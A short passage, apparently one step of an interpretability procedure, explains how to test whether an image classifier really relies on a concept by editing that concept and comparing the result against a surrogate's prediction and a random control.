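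6. Intervene on a top concept. First confirm its label on new images. Then edit the concept in the input or transplant its score, run the original classifier, and compare the change with the surrogate's prediction and with a random change of the same size. If the classifier doesn't react, change any redundant concepts at the same time. If it still doesn't react, there is no evidence that the classifier relies on the concept, whatever its share.
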